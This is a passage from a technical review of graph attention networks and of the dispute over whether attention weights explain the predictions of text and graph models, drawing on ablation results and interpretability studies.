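With random labels on Cora's edges, the one-layer GAT almost ignored its neighbours, as expected if the conservation law is the obstacle. The deeper GATs kept averaging over their neighbours, while GATE's self-weights rose towards 1. Starting GAT's attention parameters at zero made little difference, with accuracies of 100%, 52.7% and 36.2% for one, two and five layers. GATE's initial attention values alone therefore do not explain its advantage.

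GraphSAGE, which has no attention weights, did nearly as well as GATE because it handles a node's own vector separately.

In this test, neighbours with the same label have identical features, so a GAT's first layer must score them the same as the node itself. A node with three such neighbours cannot have a self-weight above 0.25, but averaging in identical vectors does no harm. With Cora's original labels, most neighbours share the node's label, so a low self-weight is not a sign of failure, and the drop in accuracy is better evidence.

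The second test instead used labels that depended mainly on other nodes' features. Mustafa and Burkholz gave each node of a random graph two random features, passed them through one to three layers of an untrained GAT that left out each node's link to itself, and clustered the outputs into two classes. When the untrained GAT had three layers, trained GATs with three, four and five layers averaged 83.8%, 75.9% and 83.9% over five runs, while GATE averaged 88.6%, 89.0% and 87.8%. In the runs they plotted, the four- and five-layer GATE models averaged over neighbours in only three layers, but GAT did so in every layer.

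### Results on real datasets

Mustafa and Burkholz also used five benchmarks that Platonov and colleagues assembled for heterophilic learning. They first tested plain networks of five or ten layers, then repeated the comparison with skip connections and normalisation. GAT-sep and GATE-sep keep a node's own vector separate from the average over its neighbours. The scores are accuracies for the first two datasets and areas under the ROC curve (where 50 is chance) for the other three.

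| Dataset | Perceptron, plain | GAT, plain | GATE, plain | GAT with skips | GAT-sep with skips | GATE-sep with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 65.1 | 26.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| amazon-ratings | 43.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| minesweeper | 50.7 | 50.8 | 66.1 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| tolokers | 62.7 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| questions | 59.4 | 57.7 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

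On roman-empire, GATE beat GAT by almost 50 points in the plain setting. But GAT rose from 26.1% to 80.9% in the second setting with the same attention rule. A skip connection carries a node's own vector past the averaging step, so the layer doesn't need a large self-weight to preserve it. When both models kept the node's vector separate, GATE led by only 0.3 to 1.8 points.

GATE also did well on the larger Open Graph Benchmark datasets. Its 79.6% on ogbn-arxiv in 2024 beat the previous record of 78.0%, and it scored 86.2% on ogbn-products and 35.3% on ogbn-mag. These scores are 2.7 to 7.7 points above those of Brody and colleagues' GATv2 models, but GATE had five to twelve layers and the GATv2 models had two or three, so depth and attention may both have contributed to the gains.

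### Are GATE's weights an explanation?

Mustafa and Burkholz call GATE's self-weights interpretable because the weights indicate how much a node's own features matter relative to the graph around it. The synthetic tests give this some support, since the right amount of averaging was known in advance and GATE's weights matched it, including the number of layers that should average.

The evidence from real data is that the self-weights agree with homophily. Most were close to 1 on roman-empire, where homophily is 0.05, and they were lower on minesweeper, where it is 0.68. But homophily is a poor standard here. On roman-empire, GraphSAGE scored 85.7% and a perceptron with skip connections scored 65.9%, so the neighbours carry a lot of useful information. GATE also beat the plain perceptron there by 10 points, even though it gave most of the weight to the nodes themselves.

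Actor is a harder case for the claim. GATE did most of its averaging there on the input features, which Mustafa and Burkholz take to mean that those features are more informative for the task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, the perceptron beat both the GCN and GAT on Actor, so heavy averaging by a model does not necessarily mean that the task called for it.

After one round of averaging, a node's vector already contains information from its neighbours. A self-weight of 1 in the third layer preserves that information, so it does not mean that the prediction depends only on the node's own features. Removing neighbours from the trained models to see which predictions change would test more directly whether the predictions depend on them, but Mustafa and Burkholz did not do this.

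## Replacing learned attention with a plain average

The most direct way to test whether learned attention matters is to make all the attention weights in each neighbourhood equal and see what changes. Researchers can train a new model with equal weights from the start, or equalise the attention weights in an already trained model. The two tests measure different things and can give very different results.

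### Retraining and re-evaluating

Retraining shows how well the rest of the model can do without learned weights, since the other parameters can adapt and may take over what attention did. Suppose a neighbourhood has two nodes whose transformed vectors are one-dimensional, with values 1 and −1, and whose attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The layer's output is 0.6. A model with equal weights gives the same output if it learns to transform the nodes to 1.6 and −0.4 instead.

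The original GAT's attention is fairly easy to replace in this way. If the sums inside LeakyReLU are all positive, the receiver's term cancels and each weight is proportional to $e^{v_j}$, where $v_j$ is the neighbour's term. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{v_j}\, W h_j = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} e^{v_k}\Big)\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j$$

The left side is a plain average of rescaled vectors, and it equals the attention output apart from one positive factor per neighbourhood. An earlier layer can learn much of this rescaling, but it cannot reproduce the receiver-dependent weights that DictionaryLookup requires, because each neighbour has only one vector for all its receivers.

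Re-evaluating a trained model without retraining it leaves the other parameters fixed, so the test measures how much that particular model depends on its uneven weights. In the example with two nodes, the output falls from 0.6 to 0. A large drop in accuracy can overstate the value of attention, because the later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training. Accuracy can also rise, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports both drops and rises for trained text models with all their attention made uniform.

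In *PANDA*, Jain, Belotti and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a different component, an extra message path they added to existing models. When they retrained one model without this path, accuracy on the roman-empire dataset was 2.1 points lower. When they switched the path off in the trained models, it fell by 27.7 points. On a dataset of Telegram users, the drops were 11.2 and 54.0 points. A retrained model could therefore recover most of the lost accuracy by other means.

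### The constant-attention GAT

As a retraining test, Veličković and colleagues trained their constant-score baseline on PPI with the same three-layer architecture as the full GAT. The table gives micro-averaged F1 scores on the two test graphs. The GAT results are averages over 10 runs.

| Model | F1 on PPI |
|---|---|
| Perceptron without the graph | 0.422 |
| Best GraphSAGE result from Hamilton and colleagues | 0.612 |
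| Best GraphSAGE result after changing its architecture | 0.768 |
| GAT with constant attention | 0.934 ± 0.006 |
| GAT with learned attention | 0.973 ± 0.002 |

The full GAT beat the best GraphSAGE model by 20.5 points, but 16.6 of those points remained when all the attention weights were equal. Those 16.6 points came from other parts of the design, such as wider layers, skip connections and the use of every neighbour rather than a sample. Learned attention added the other 3.9 points, a substantial gain that cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.066 to 0.027.

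Model size does not explain the gain. The scoring vectors contain about 5,500 parameters, compared with roughly 1.8 million in the matrices that transform the features. Constant attention also leaves the total width unchanged. With equal weights, four 256-feature heads together do the same calculation as one 1,024-feature head. The gain is consistent with the very uneven attention weights that Li and colleagues later measured on PPI.

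Veličković and colleagues did not report results with a plain average for the citation networks, where they instead compared GAT with a GCN that also had 64 hidden features. GAT was 1.6 points more accurate on Cora and Citeseer, and the two were equal on Pubmed. They suggested that the gains might come from giving neighbours different weights, but the trained weights on Cora and Citeseer were almost equal, so other differences between the models are more likely causes. For example, GAT does not scale neighbours by their degree, and its dropout hides a random selection of neighbours at each training step.

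The same problem affects other comparisons between a GAT and a GCN. In *A Network Science Approach to Granular Time Series Segmentation* (2025), replacing GAT layers with GCN layers of the same depth and width lowered the average F1 from 0.916 to 0.877, with a consistent gap across datasets. But the swap also introduced fixed weights that depend on degree. The comparison in *GTIN* (2026), a model for predicting events in graphs that change over time, is cleaner because it replaces attention over neighbours with a simple mean. This made predictions worse, particularly for nodes in dense or varied parts of the graph. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of attention's higher weights on more relevant neighbours, but the drop alone cannot establish that explanation.

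### Attention over neighbours and over relations

A heterogeneous graph has several types of node and edge. In the ACM citation network, for example, papers connect to authors, subjects and other papers. A model can use attention to weight neighbours of the same type, such as a paper's authors, and to weight the relations, such as authorship against subject. In *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022) call the first neighbour attention and the second semantic attention. They removed each in turn.

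They tested two existing models. HAN calculates neighbour attention and semantic attention separately. HGB is a multi-layer GAT that applies one softmax to all of a node's neighbours, with the edge type as an extra input to the score. To remove neighbour attention from HGB, they averaged the weights within each relation. To remove semantic attention, they rescaled the weights so that every relation had the same total.

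If the model gives a paper's two authors weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and its subject 0.4, removing neighbour attention changes the weights to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Removing semantic attention instead changes them to about 0.42, 0.08 and 0.5. The table shows how removing each kind of attention affects macro-averaged F1, in per cent, over 20 runs with different data splits.

| Model | Dataset | Full model | No neighbour attention | No semantic attention |
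|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | DBLP | 92.59 | 92.75 | 92.19 |
| HAN | ACM | 90.30 | 90.61 | 89.78 |
| HGB | DBLP | 94.15 | 94.20 | 93.77 |
| HGB | ACM | 93.09 | 93.11 | 92.32 |

Removing neighbour attention never lowered the score, while removing semantic attention lowered it every time, though by less than a point. Yang and colleagues call semantic attention "essential", but the drop is so small that the word is too strong for these two datasets.

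The experiment was prompted by the observation that a well-trained HGB model gives similar weights to all the neighbours within a relation, so averaging those weights changes little. The weights around a node can still be uneven if the model favours one relation over another. Low entropy across the whole neighbourhood would then suggest selective attention, although the model was distinguishing only between types of edge.

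Yang and colleagues' model, SeHGNN, averages neighbours once before training and learns only how to combine the relations. This saves a lot of computation, since aggregating neighbours with attention took more than 85% of the running time in HAN and HGB. Replacing the average with GAT attention lowered SeHGNN's macro F1 on all four benchmark datasets, by 1.0 to 2.6 points on three of them and from 51.9 to 33.2 on Freebase. A GAT can reproduce a plain average by setting its scoring vector to zero, so these losses probably reflect difficulties in training rather than a limit on what attention can represent.

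### Why normalised weights compete

Because softmax weights sum to one, a layer can raise one neighbour's weight only by lowering others. If ten neighbours are all highly relevant, each gets a weight of about 0.1, the same as if none of them were relevant.

A sigmoid function avoids this competition by turning each score into a number between 0 and 1 separately:

| Scores of ten neighbours | Softmax weight of each | Sigmoid weight of each |
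|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| All −3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A layer can still separate two groups despite this competition. If five of the ten neighbours are relevant, it can give each of them a weight of about 0.2 and the others almost nothing.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, describe a related limit on the output. A weighted average always lies between the vectors it combines, so ten neighbours with a value of 1 produce the same output as one such neighbour, whereas a sum would produce 10. A layer with normalised weights therefore loses information about the number of relevant neighbours, unless the model receives it in another way. In their synthetic tests, models with softmax attention learned well over a narrower range of training settings than models without this constraint.

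*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025), a theoretical study of text models, finds that softmax attention separates relevant inputs well only when they are a small fraction of the total. Graph neighbourhoods are often so small that two or three relevant neighbours make up a large share, though the study's experiments used GPT-2 rather than graphs.

### Uniform weights on hypergraphs

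Competition is the main concern of Jain and colleagues, who work with hypergraphs. A hyperedge can join any number of nodes, such as everyone on an email. Their models pass messages in two stages, first from nodes to the hyperedges that contain them and then from hyperedges back to nodes. PANDA is an add-on for such models. Its main path mixes GAT-style attention weights with the original model's fixed weights, and its auxiliary path adds a second, separately transformed message. The auxiliary weight is

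$$\alpha^{\text{aux}} = (1 - \alpha^{\text{main}})\, g$$

where $g$ is a sigmoid gate. These weights do not have to sum to one, so several senders can all have high values.

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report how often the learned attention weights in the main path were uniform, averaged over ten trained models per dataset. They counted a group as uniform if every weight was within one millionth of an equal share, and excluded single-member groups. The paper defines the attention scores with GATv2's rule, although tuning could also select the original GAT rule.

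| Dataset | Uniform groups, nodes to hyperedges | Uniform groups, hyperedges to nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Cornell | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| Roman-empire | 18.4% | 0.1% |
| Telegram | 100% | 0.0% |
| Texas | 41.4% | 0.1% |

The tolerance is so strict that these figures provide little evidence about near-uniform attention. In the first layer of the Citeseer GATs that Li and colleagues measured, the largest difference within a neighbourhood averaged 0.001. A difference of that size would exceed the tolerance by a factor of about a thousand, so the 0% for Citeseer is compatible with weights that are practically equal.

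Weights that are equal to six decimal places suggest that the scores carry no information. Jain and colleagues attribute the Telegram result to the data. Each node's only feature is a random number unrelated to its class, so the training loss gives the first stage no useful signal, and the penalty on large parameters shrinks its scoring parameters towards zero. To support this, they measured the gate that mixes learned and fixed weights. The norm of the gate's matrix was about 0.003 in the first stage and 0.54 in the second, where the inputs had already passed through the hypergraph. They do not give the norms for the attention scores, but the same argument applies to them.

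On Telegram, every group was uniform in one stage and none in the other, so it helps to report the stages separately. The four layers of the roman-empire model also differed. In the first stage, 54.8% of groups were uniform in layer 1, about 9% in layers 2 and 3, and 1.0% in layer 4.

Jain and colleagues tested whether competition lowers accuracy by normalising the auxiliary weights to sum to one while keeping the number of parameters the same. Across four models and eight datasets, the version without normalisation was more accurate in 27 of 32 comparisons, and its average advantage over all 32 was 2.6 points.

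Two small datasets account for about 60% of the total gain. Telegram has 245 nodes and email-Enron has 143, so a single test node in email-Enron changes the score by almost three percentage points. On Citeseer and Pubmed, normalisation made almost no difference on average. The best evidence comes from roman-empire, which has 22,662 nodes. All four models did better there without normalisation, by 0.7 to 5.3 points.

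The comparison also changes the sum of the weights as well as the competition between them. A Telegram hyperedge has about 50 members on average, and the auxiliary weights in its first stage average 0.40, so they add up to around 20 instead of 1. Without normalisation, larger groups can produce larger messages, and group size may be useful when the node features are random. Some of the gain on Telegram may therefore come from preserving information about size. Dividing the sigmoid weights by the number of members would remove most of this effect and still let each weight vary independently.

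### Slower learning in a pricing model

An effect on training may also not show up in final accuracy. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (Villarrubia-Martin, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated rail operators to set ticket prices. Each node in the graph is a train service, and edges join services that compete, belong to the same operator or offer a connection. Two graph layers update each service's vector, and attention then combines the vectors of all the services into one summary for each operator.

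Operators took longer to learn good prices with a plain average than with learned attention, but they eventually earned similar revenue. The comparison covered a market of 18 services and another of 63, using three runs of a million training steps.

The learned weights were not uniform after 200,000 steps, when attention still had an advantage. Operators gave more weight to their own services, whose sales and profits they could see. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues conclude that the graph layers later compensate for the missing attention by encoding the relevant information in the service vectors. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also show the weights only at that early point, so the weights may have become more uniform by the end, or stayed uneven without affecting revenue.

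This model's attention pools every service rather than a node's neighbours, so the result does not carry over directly to a GAT layer. The model's graph layers already take a plain average within each relation, with a separate matrix for each, much like the models without neighbour attention in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### What a null result shows

If a model retrained with equal attention weights is as accurate as the original, learned attention was not needed to reach that accuracy on that dataset. The original model may still depend on its attention weights, and those weights may be far from equal.

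In *MOSAIC*, a study of epileptic seizures, Jalali and Shoaran (2026) used attention to learn the connections between electrodes in a patient's brain. They tested the model on patients who were not in the training data. The table gives Cohen's kappa on two sets of recordings. Kappa measures agreement with expert labels beyond chance, and its maximum here is 100.

| Weights between electrodes | Short recordings | Long recordings |
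|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Learned | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Learned, with a penalty for changing over time | 51.1 | 50.6 |

The ordinary learned weights were concentrated on fewer than half of the electrodes but performed no better than equal weights. The version trained with the penalty performed best, although its weights were close to uniform, with an effective spread over about 92% of the electrodes. Uneven weights therefore do not always improve accuracy, and a model with nearly even weights can still outperform a plain average. However, the penalty may have helped training in other ways. Equalising the weights in the finished model would show whether its predictions depend on the small differences that remain.

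Even that test can miss changes if researchers report only overall accuracy. When Jain and colleagues switched off the auxiliary path in their trained models for Texas, average accuracy did not change because the path had corrected the predictions for 3.2% of the test nodes and made them wrong for another 3.2%. To find out whether a model uses its attention weights, researchers need to equalise them in the trained model and compare its predictions before and after, node by node.

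## The dispute over attention as explanation in text models

Researchers who study text models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that they mostly do not. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the evidence did not support such a general claim, and that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Neither paper is about graphs, but many of their tests and arguments also make sense for a graph attention layer.

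The models in this dispute process a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the words in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer averages these vectors with softmax weights, and a final layer predicts from the average. The whole text is like a single neighbourhood in a graph, with the words as its nodes.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

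Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models for seven binary classification tasks, for question answering, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes with each word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output when a word is deleted. The paper compared the word rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that two measures order 70% of word pairs the same way.

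The table gives the average tau for three datasets: movie-review sentences (SST), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), and hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes). The ranges cover the two classes. The last column is for a simpler model that transforms each word separately instead of using an LSTM.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
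|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement. Each word's vector can contain information from the whole text, but a heat map shows the attention weight as if it belonged to that word alone.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that Kendall's tau may be too low because it counts the order of irrelevant words, which is mostly noise. But the same noise should also affect the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, and they agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

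Next, they shuffled the weights within each text 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative movie review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the output.

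They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the movie review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01.

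Different attention weights can give the same prediction when the LSTM has spread the same information over many words. For example, a score of 0.01 corresponds to −4.6 before the final sigmoid. If each word's vector would give −4.6 by itself, any set of weights gives that score. The main exception was the Diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because only a few words in the record were strong evidence of diabetes.

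### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace chose the adversarial weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer could produce them. An average IMDb movie review has 179 words, and a binary classifier reduces the word vectors to a single number, so it is not surprising that many different weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests and run them on binary classification tasks.

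In the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the model needs attention. They trained models with all the attention weights fixed at equal values and compared the F1 scores with those of ordinary models.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
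| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Equal weights did about as well as learned weights on AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that these datasets cannot settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a task doesn't require attention, finding other weights that give the same prediction provides little evidence about attention on tasks that do. They dropped both datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

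The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since equal weights lower the score by 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. The test involves retraining, so the original model may still depend on its weights, and anyone reading a heat map from a trained AG News model still needs to know whether it is faithful. Excluding such datasets makes sense for judging what attention can do at its best, but it also excludes cases where people could easily misread the weights.

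The second test measures how much the weights vary when only the random starting values change. Across eight models, the weights were fairly stable on SST but varied a lot for negative texts in Diabetes, so the large differences in Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights are less remarkable there. This variation does not by itself make the weights unfaithful, because two models may use different words to reach the same prediction.

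For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained LSTM and had a simple network, which processes each word separately, average its word vectors with these fixed weights. The table also includes weights from the adversarial models in the fourth test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
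| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than equal weights on all four datasets, and better than the weights the simple network learned itself. They therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

The fourth test looks for adversarial weights that a whole model can learn. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the predictions of the first while using different attention weights. For each text, the loss is

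$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The new model has to produce its weights with one set of parameters for all texts.

Such models exist for IMDb and SST. The IMDb model had an F1 score of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, and the SST model had an F1 score of 0.823 with a divergence of 0.514. But for the same difference in weights, the predictions changed more than in Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text. On Diabetes, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered the F1 score to 0.690, below the score with equal weights.

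In the simple network, the adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that the adversarial models lack.

That does not settle whether either set of weights is faithful, because the simple network has no access to what the LSTM has stored at each word. An LSTM might put most of its weight on "was" because the vector there summarises "what a waste of time". That weight would be faithful to how the LSTM works but useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

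### Where they disagree

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, and they confirm that a trained model can sometimes make the same predictions with very different attention weights. The factual disagreement is mainly about how much these weights can differ from the originals when a model has to produce them for every text.

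The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. Jain and Wallace think an explanation should identify the inputs responsible for the prediction. They argue that if other weights would have given the same output, one cannot say that the model made the prediction because of the weights it had. Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as one possible explanation, and argue that the existence of another does not make it false. They also point out that some researchers only require an explanation to be plausible, and that testing plausibility needs human judges, which Jain and Wallace did not use.

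Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, so a model could put its attention weight on either one. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept a heat map that highlights only "awful" as an explanation, while Jain and Wallace would prefer one that highlights both words. More experiments cannot resolve this disagreement, although they can show whether the other word alone would have been enough.

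Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is reasonable to ask whether alternatives exist if one uses a stricter definition of explanation, which requires understanding how the whole model links inputs to outputs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

### Removal tests and a human study

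In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, leaving aside whether those vectors still represent the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final layer again on four datasets with five or ten classes.

The main models apply attention to sentences. In 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, the predicted class stayed the same both when the sentence with the highest weight was removed and when a random one was removed instead. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing the random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close.

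They then removed items in order of importance until the prediction changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking won on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results for models without an LSTM.

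Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether explanations help people understand a model. They divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them a classifier's predictions for bird photographs. Five groups also saw heat maps, three saw other explanations, and one saw no explanation. The people who saw heat maps were not significantly better than those who saw no explanation at judging when the classifier would be right or wrong.

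The study tested heat maps from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which calculate the importance of image regions. Despite its title, it did not test attention weights, and its classifier had no attention layer. The result is about how useful heat maps are to people, not whether they are faithful.

### A weight is only part of a contribution

One reason for the poor results is that an attention weight leaves out the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as

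$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector of input $j$. They measure the contribution of input $j$ by the length of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model built from attention layers. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. They found that the marker's transformed vectors are short, so it contributes little. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the marker's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A head can therefore keep its contribution small by putting most of its weight on the marker.

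Contributions also matched words more accurately than weights did in a German–English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the highest contribution, then compared the matches with human ones. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions.

The same distinction applies to graphs. Suppose a node has two neighbours, A and B, and the layer gives each of the three nodes a weight of 1/3. This is the last layer, so the two entries of each transformed vector are scores for two classes.

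| Node | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself | 1/3 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Neighbour A | 1/3 | (0, 6) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Neighbour B | 1/3 | (0, 0.06) | (0, 0.02) | 0.02 |

The output is (1, 2.02), so the model predicts the second class with 73% probability. A and B have equal weights, but A contributes 100 times as much. If A is absent and the other two weights rise to 1/2, the output is (1.5, 0.03), and that probability falls to 19%. Without B, the output is (1.5, 3), and the probability rises to 82%.

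B has some influence even though its vector is almost zero, because its weight dilutes the other two vectors. The length of a contribution does not capture this effect.

Length also ignores direction. A long vector may barely affect the predicted class, or another vector may cancel it. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's output, and the other weights stay fixed, then

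$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g^{\top} f(x_j)$$

This gradient depends on the transformed vector, which probably helps explain why it ranked inputs better than the weights in Serrano and Smith's tests. Multiplying it by $\alpha_{ij}$ estimates how much input $j$ adds to the score. Serrano and Smith also tested this product, and ranking by it often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

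On graphs with near-uniform attention, differences between contributions come mostly from the vectors. After the usual rescaling of Cora's features, a paper with 9 of the listed words has a vector of length 0.33, and one with 36 has a vector of length 0.17. With equal attention weights, the first paper's contribution in an untrained first layer would typically be about twice as large as the second's.

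### Attention as evidence in current language models

People still use attention weights to trace a language model's output back to parts of its input, although these models have many attention layers with many heads each. *AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on finding the malicious text behind a manipulated answer, describes a simple baseline that scores each passage by the average attention weight between its words and the answer. This baseline can miss a long passage in which only one sentence matters, because the other sentences lower the average.

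Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested attention in cases where they knew which text a model had used. For example, they gave models a passage placing the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model answered "Newport" without the passage but "Ankara" with it, it must have used the passage. Across five language models and four datasets, attention was poor at identifying the text used in most scenarios. A method that uses only the attention heads most important for drawing on the passage did best, but it became less accurate with longer texts and favoured the earlier of two passages.

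Choosing the right heads also made a large difference for Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s$ by

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they blocked random parts of the input and measured how the probability of the answer changed. They used 2,000 examples with 32 versions of each.

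On new examples, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer. A plain average over heads did poorly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights can therefore contain useful evidence even when their average is misleading. But AT2's accuracy comes from fitting the weights to removal experiments, so it does not show that unadjusted weights are faithful.

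Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine attention with both the transformed vector and the gradient, much like the product above. They also distinguish between testing an explanation by removing words and letting the model recompute its attention weights, and removing words but keeping the original weights. Keeping the weights isolates the effect of losing the words' content, while recomputing them also includes the effect of attention shifting to the remaining words. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when computing gradients but recomputed them in their leave-one-out test.

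Another approach is to change the weights directly and see whether the model behaves differently. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small language models. This had no clear effect in two models, and in a third it had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. The fourth did worse, but Dangal and Shakya tested it with only two random seeds.

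Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention weights mostly describe a model's processing without controlling it. Their evidence is limited because the change in weights was small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average weight on these tokens five positions back rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they did not check the change at longer distances. Raising the weights of one group of words also does not test whether the original weights correctly show which words mattered.

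### What carries over to graph layers

The difference between a weight and a contribution also applies to graph attention, but the original GAT uses the same vector, $W h_j$, both to compute the scores and to form the average. BERT uses separate matrices for these, so an input can easily have a high score and a vector near zero. In GAT, if a neighbour's transformed vector is near zero, its neighbour term is also near zero, and it gets a larger weight than the others only if their terms are negative.

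The argument about recurrent encoders applies only partly to GATs. In a GAT's first layer, each vector comes from a single node's features, as in the text models without an encoder. In the second layer, the vectors already mix information from several nodes. If every closed neighbourhood has five members with equal weights, a neighbour's own features make up only a fifth of the average used to compute its vector. A large weight in the second layer then applies mostly to information from the nodes around that neighbour, including the receiving node. Unlike in an LSTM, however, the graph limits how far information travels, and the first layer's weights show how the nodes were mixed.

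Alternative weights are also harder to find in small neighbourhoods. With 179 words and one output number, many different sets of weights give the same prediction. A neighbourhood of five has only four free weights, while keeping all seven of Cora's class probabilities the same in the last layer imposes six conditions. No other weights give exactly the same output unless some of the neighbours' vectors are alike, as they may be in a homophilic graph.

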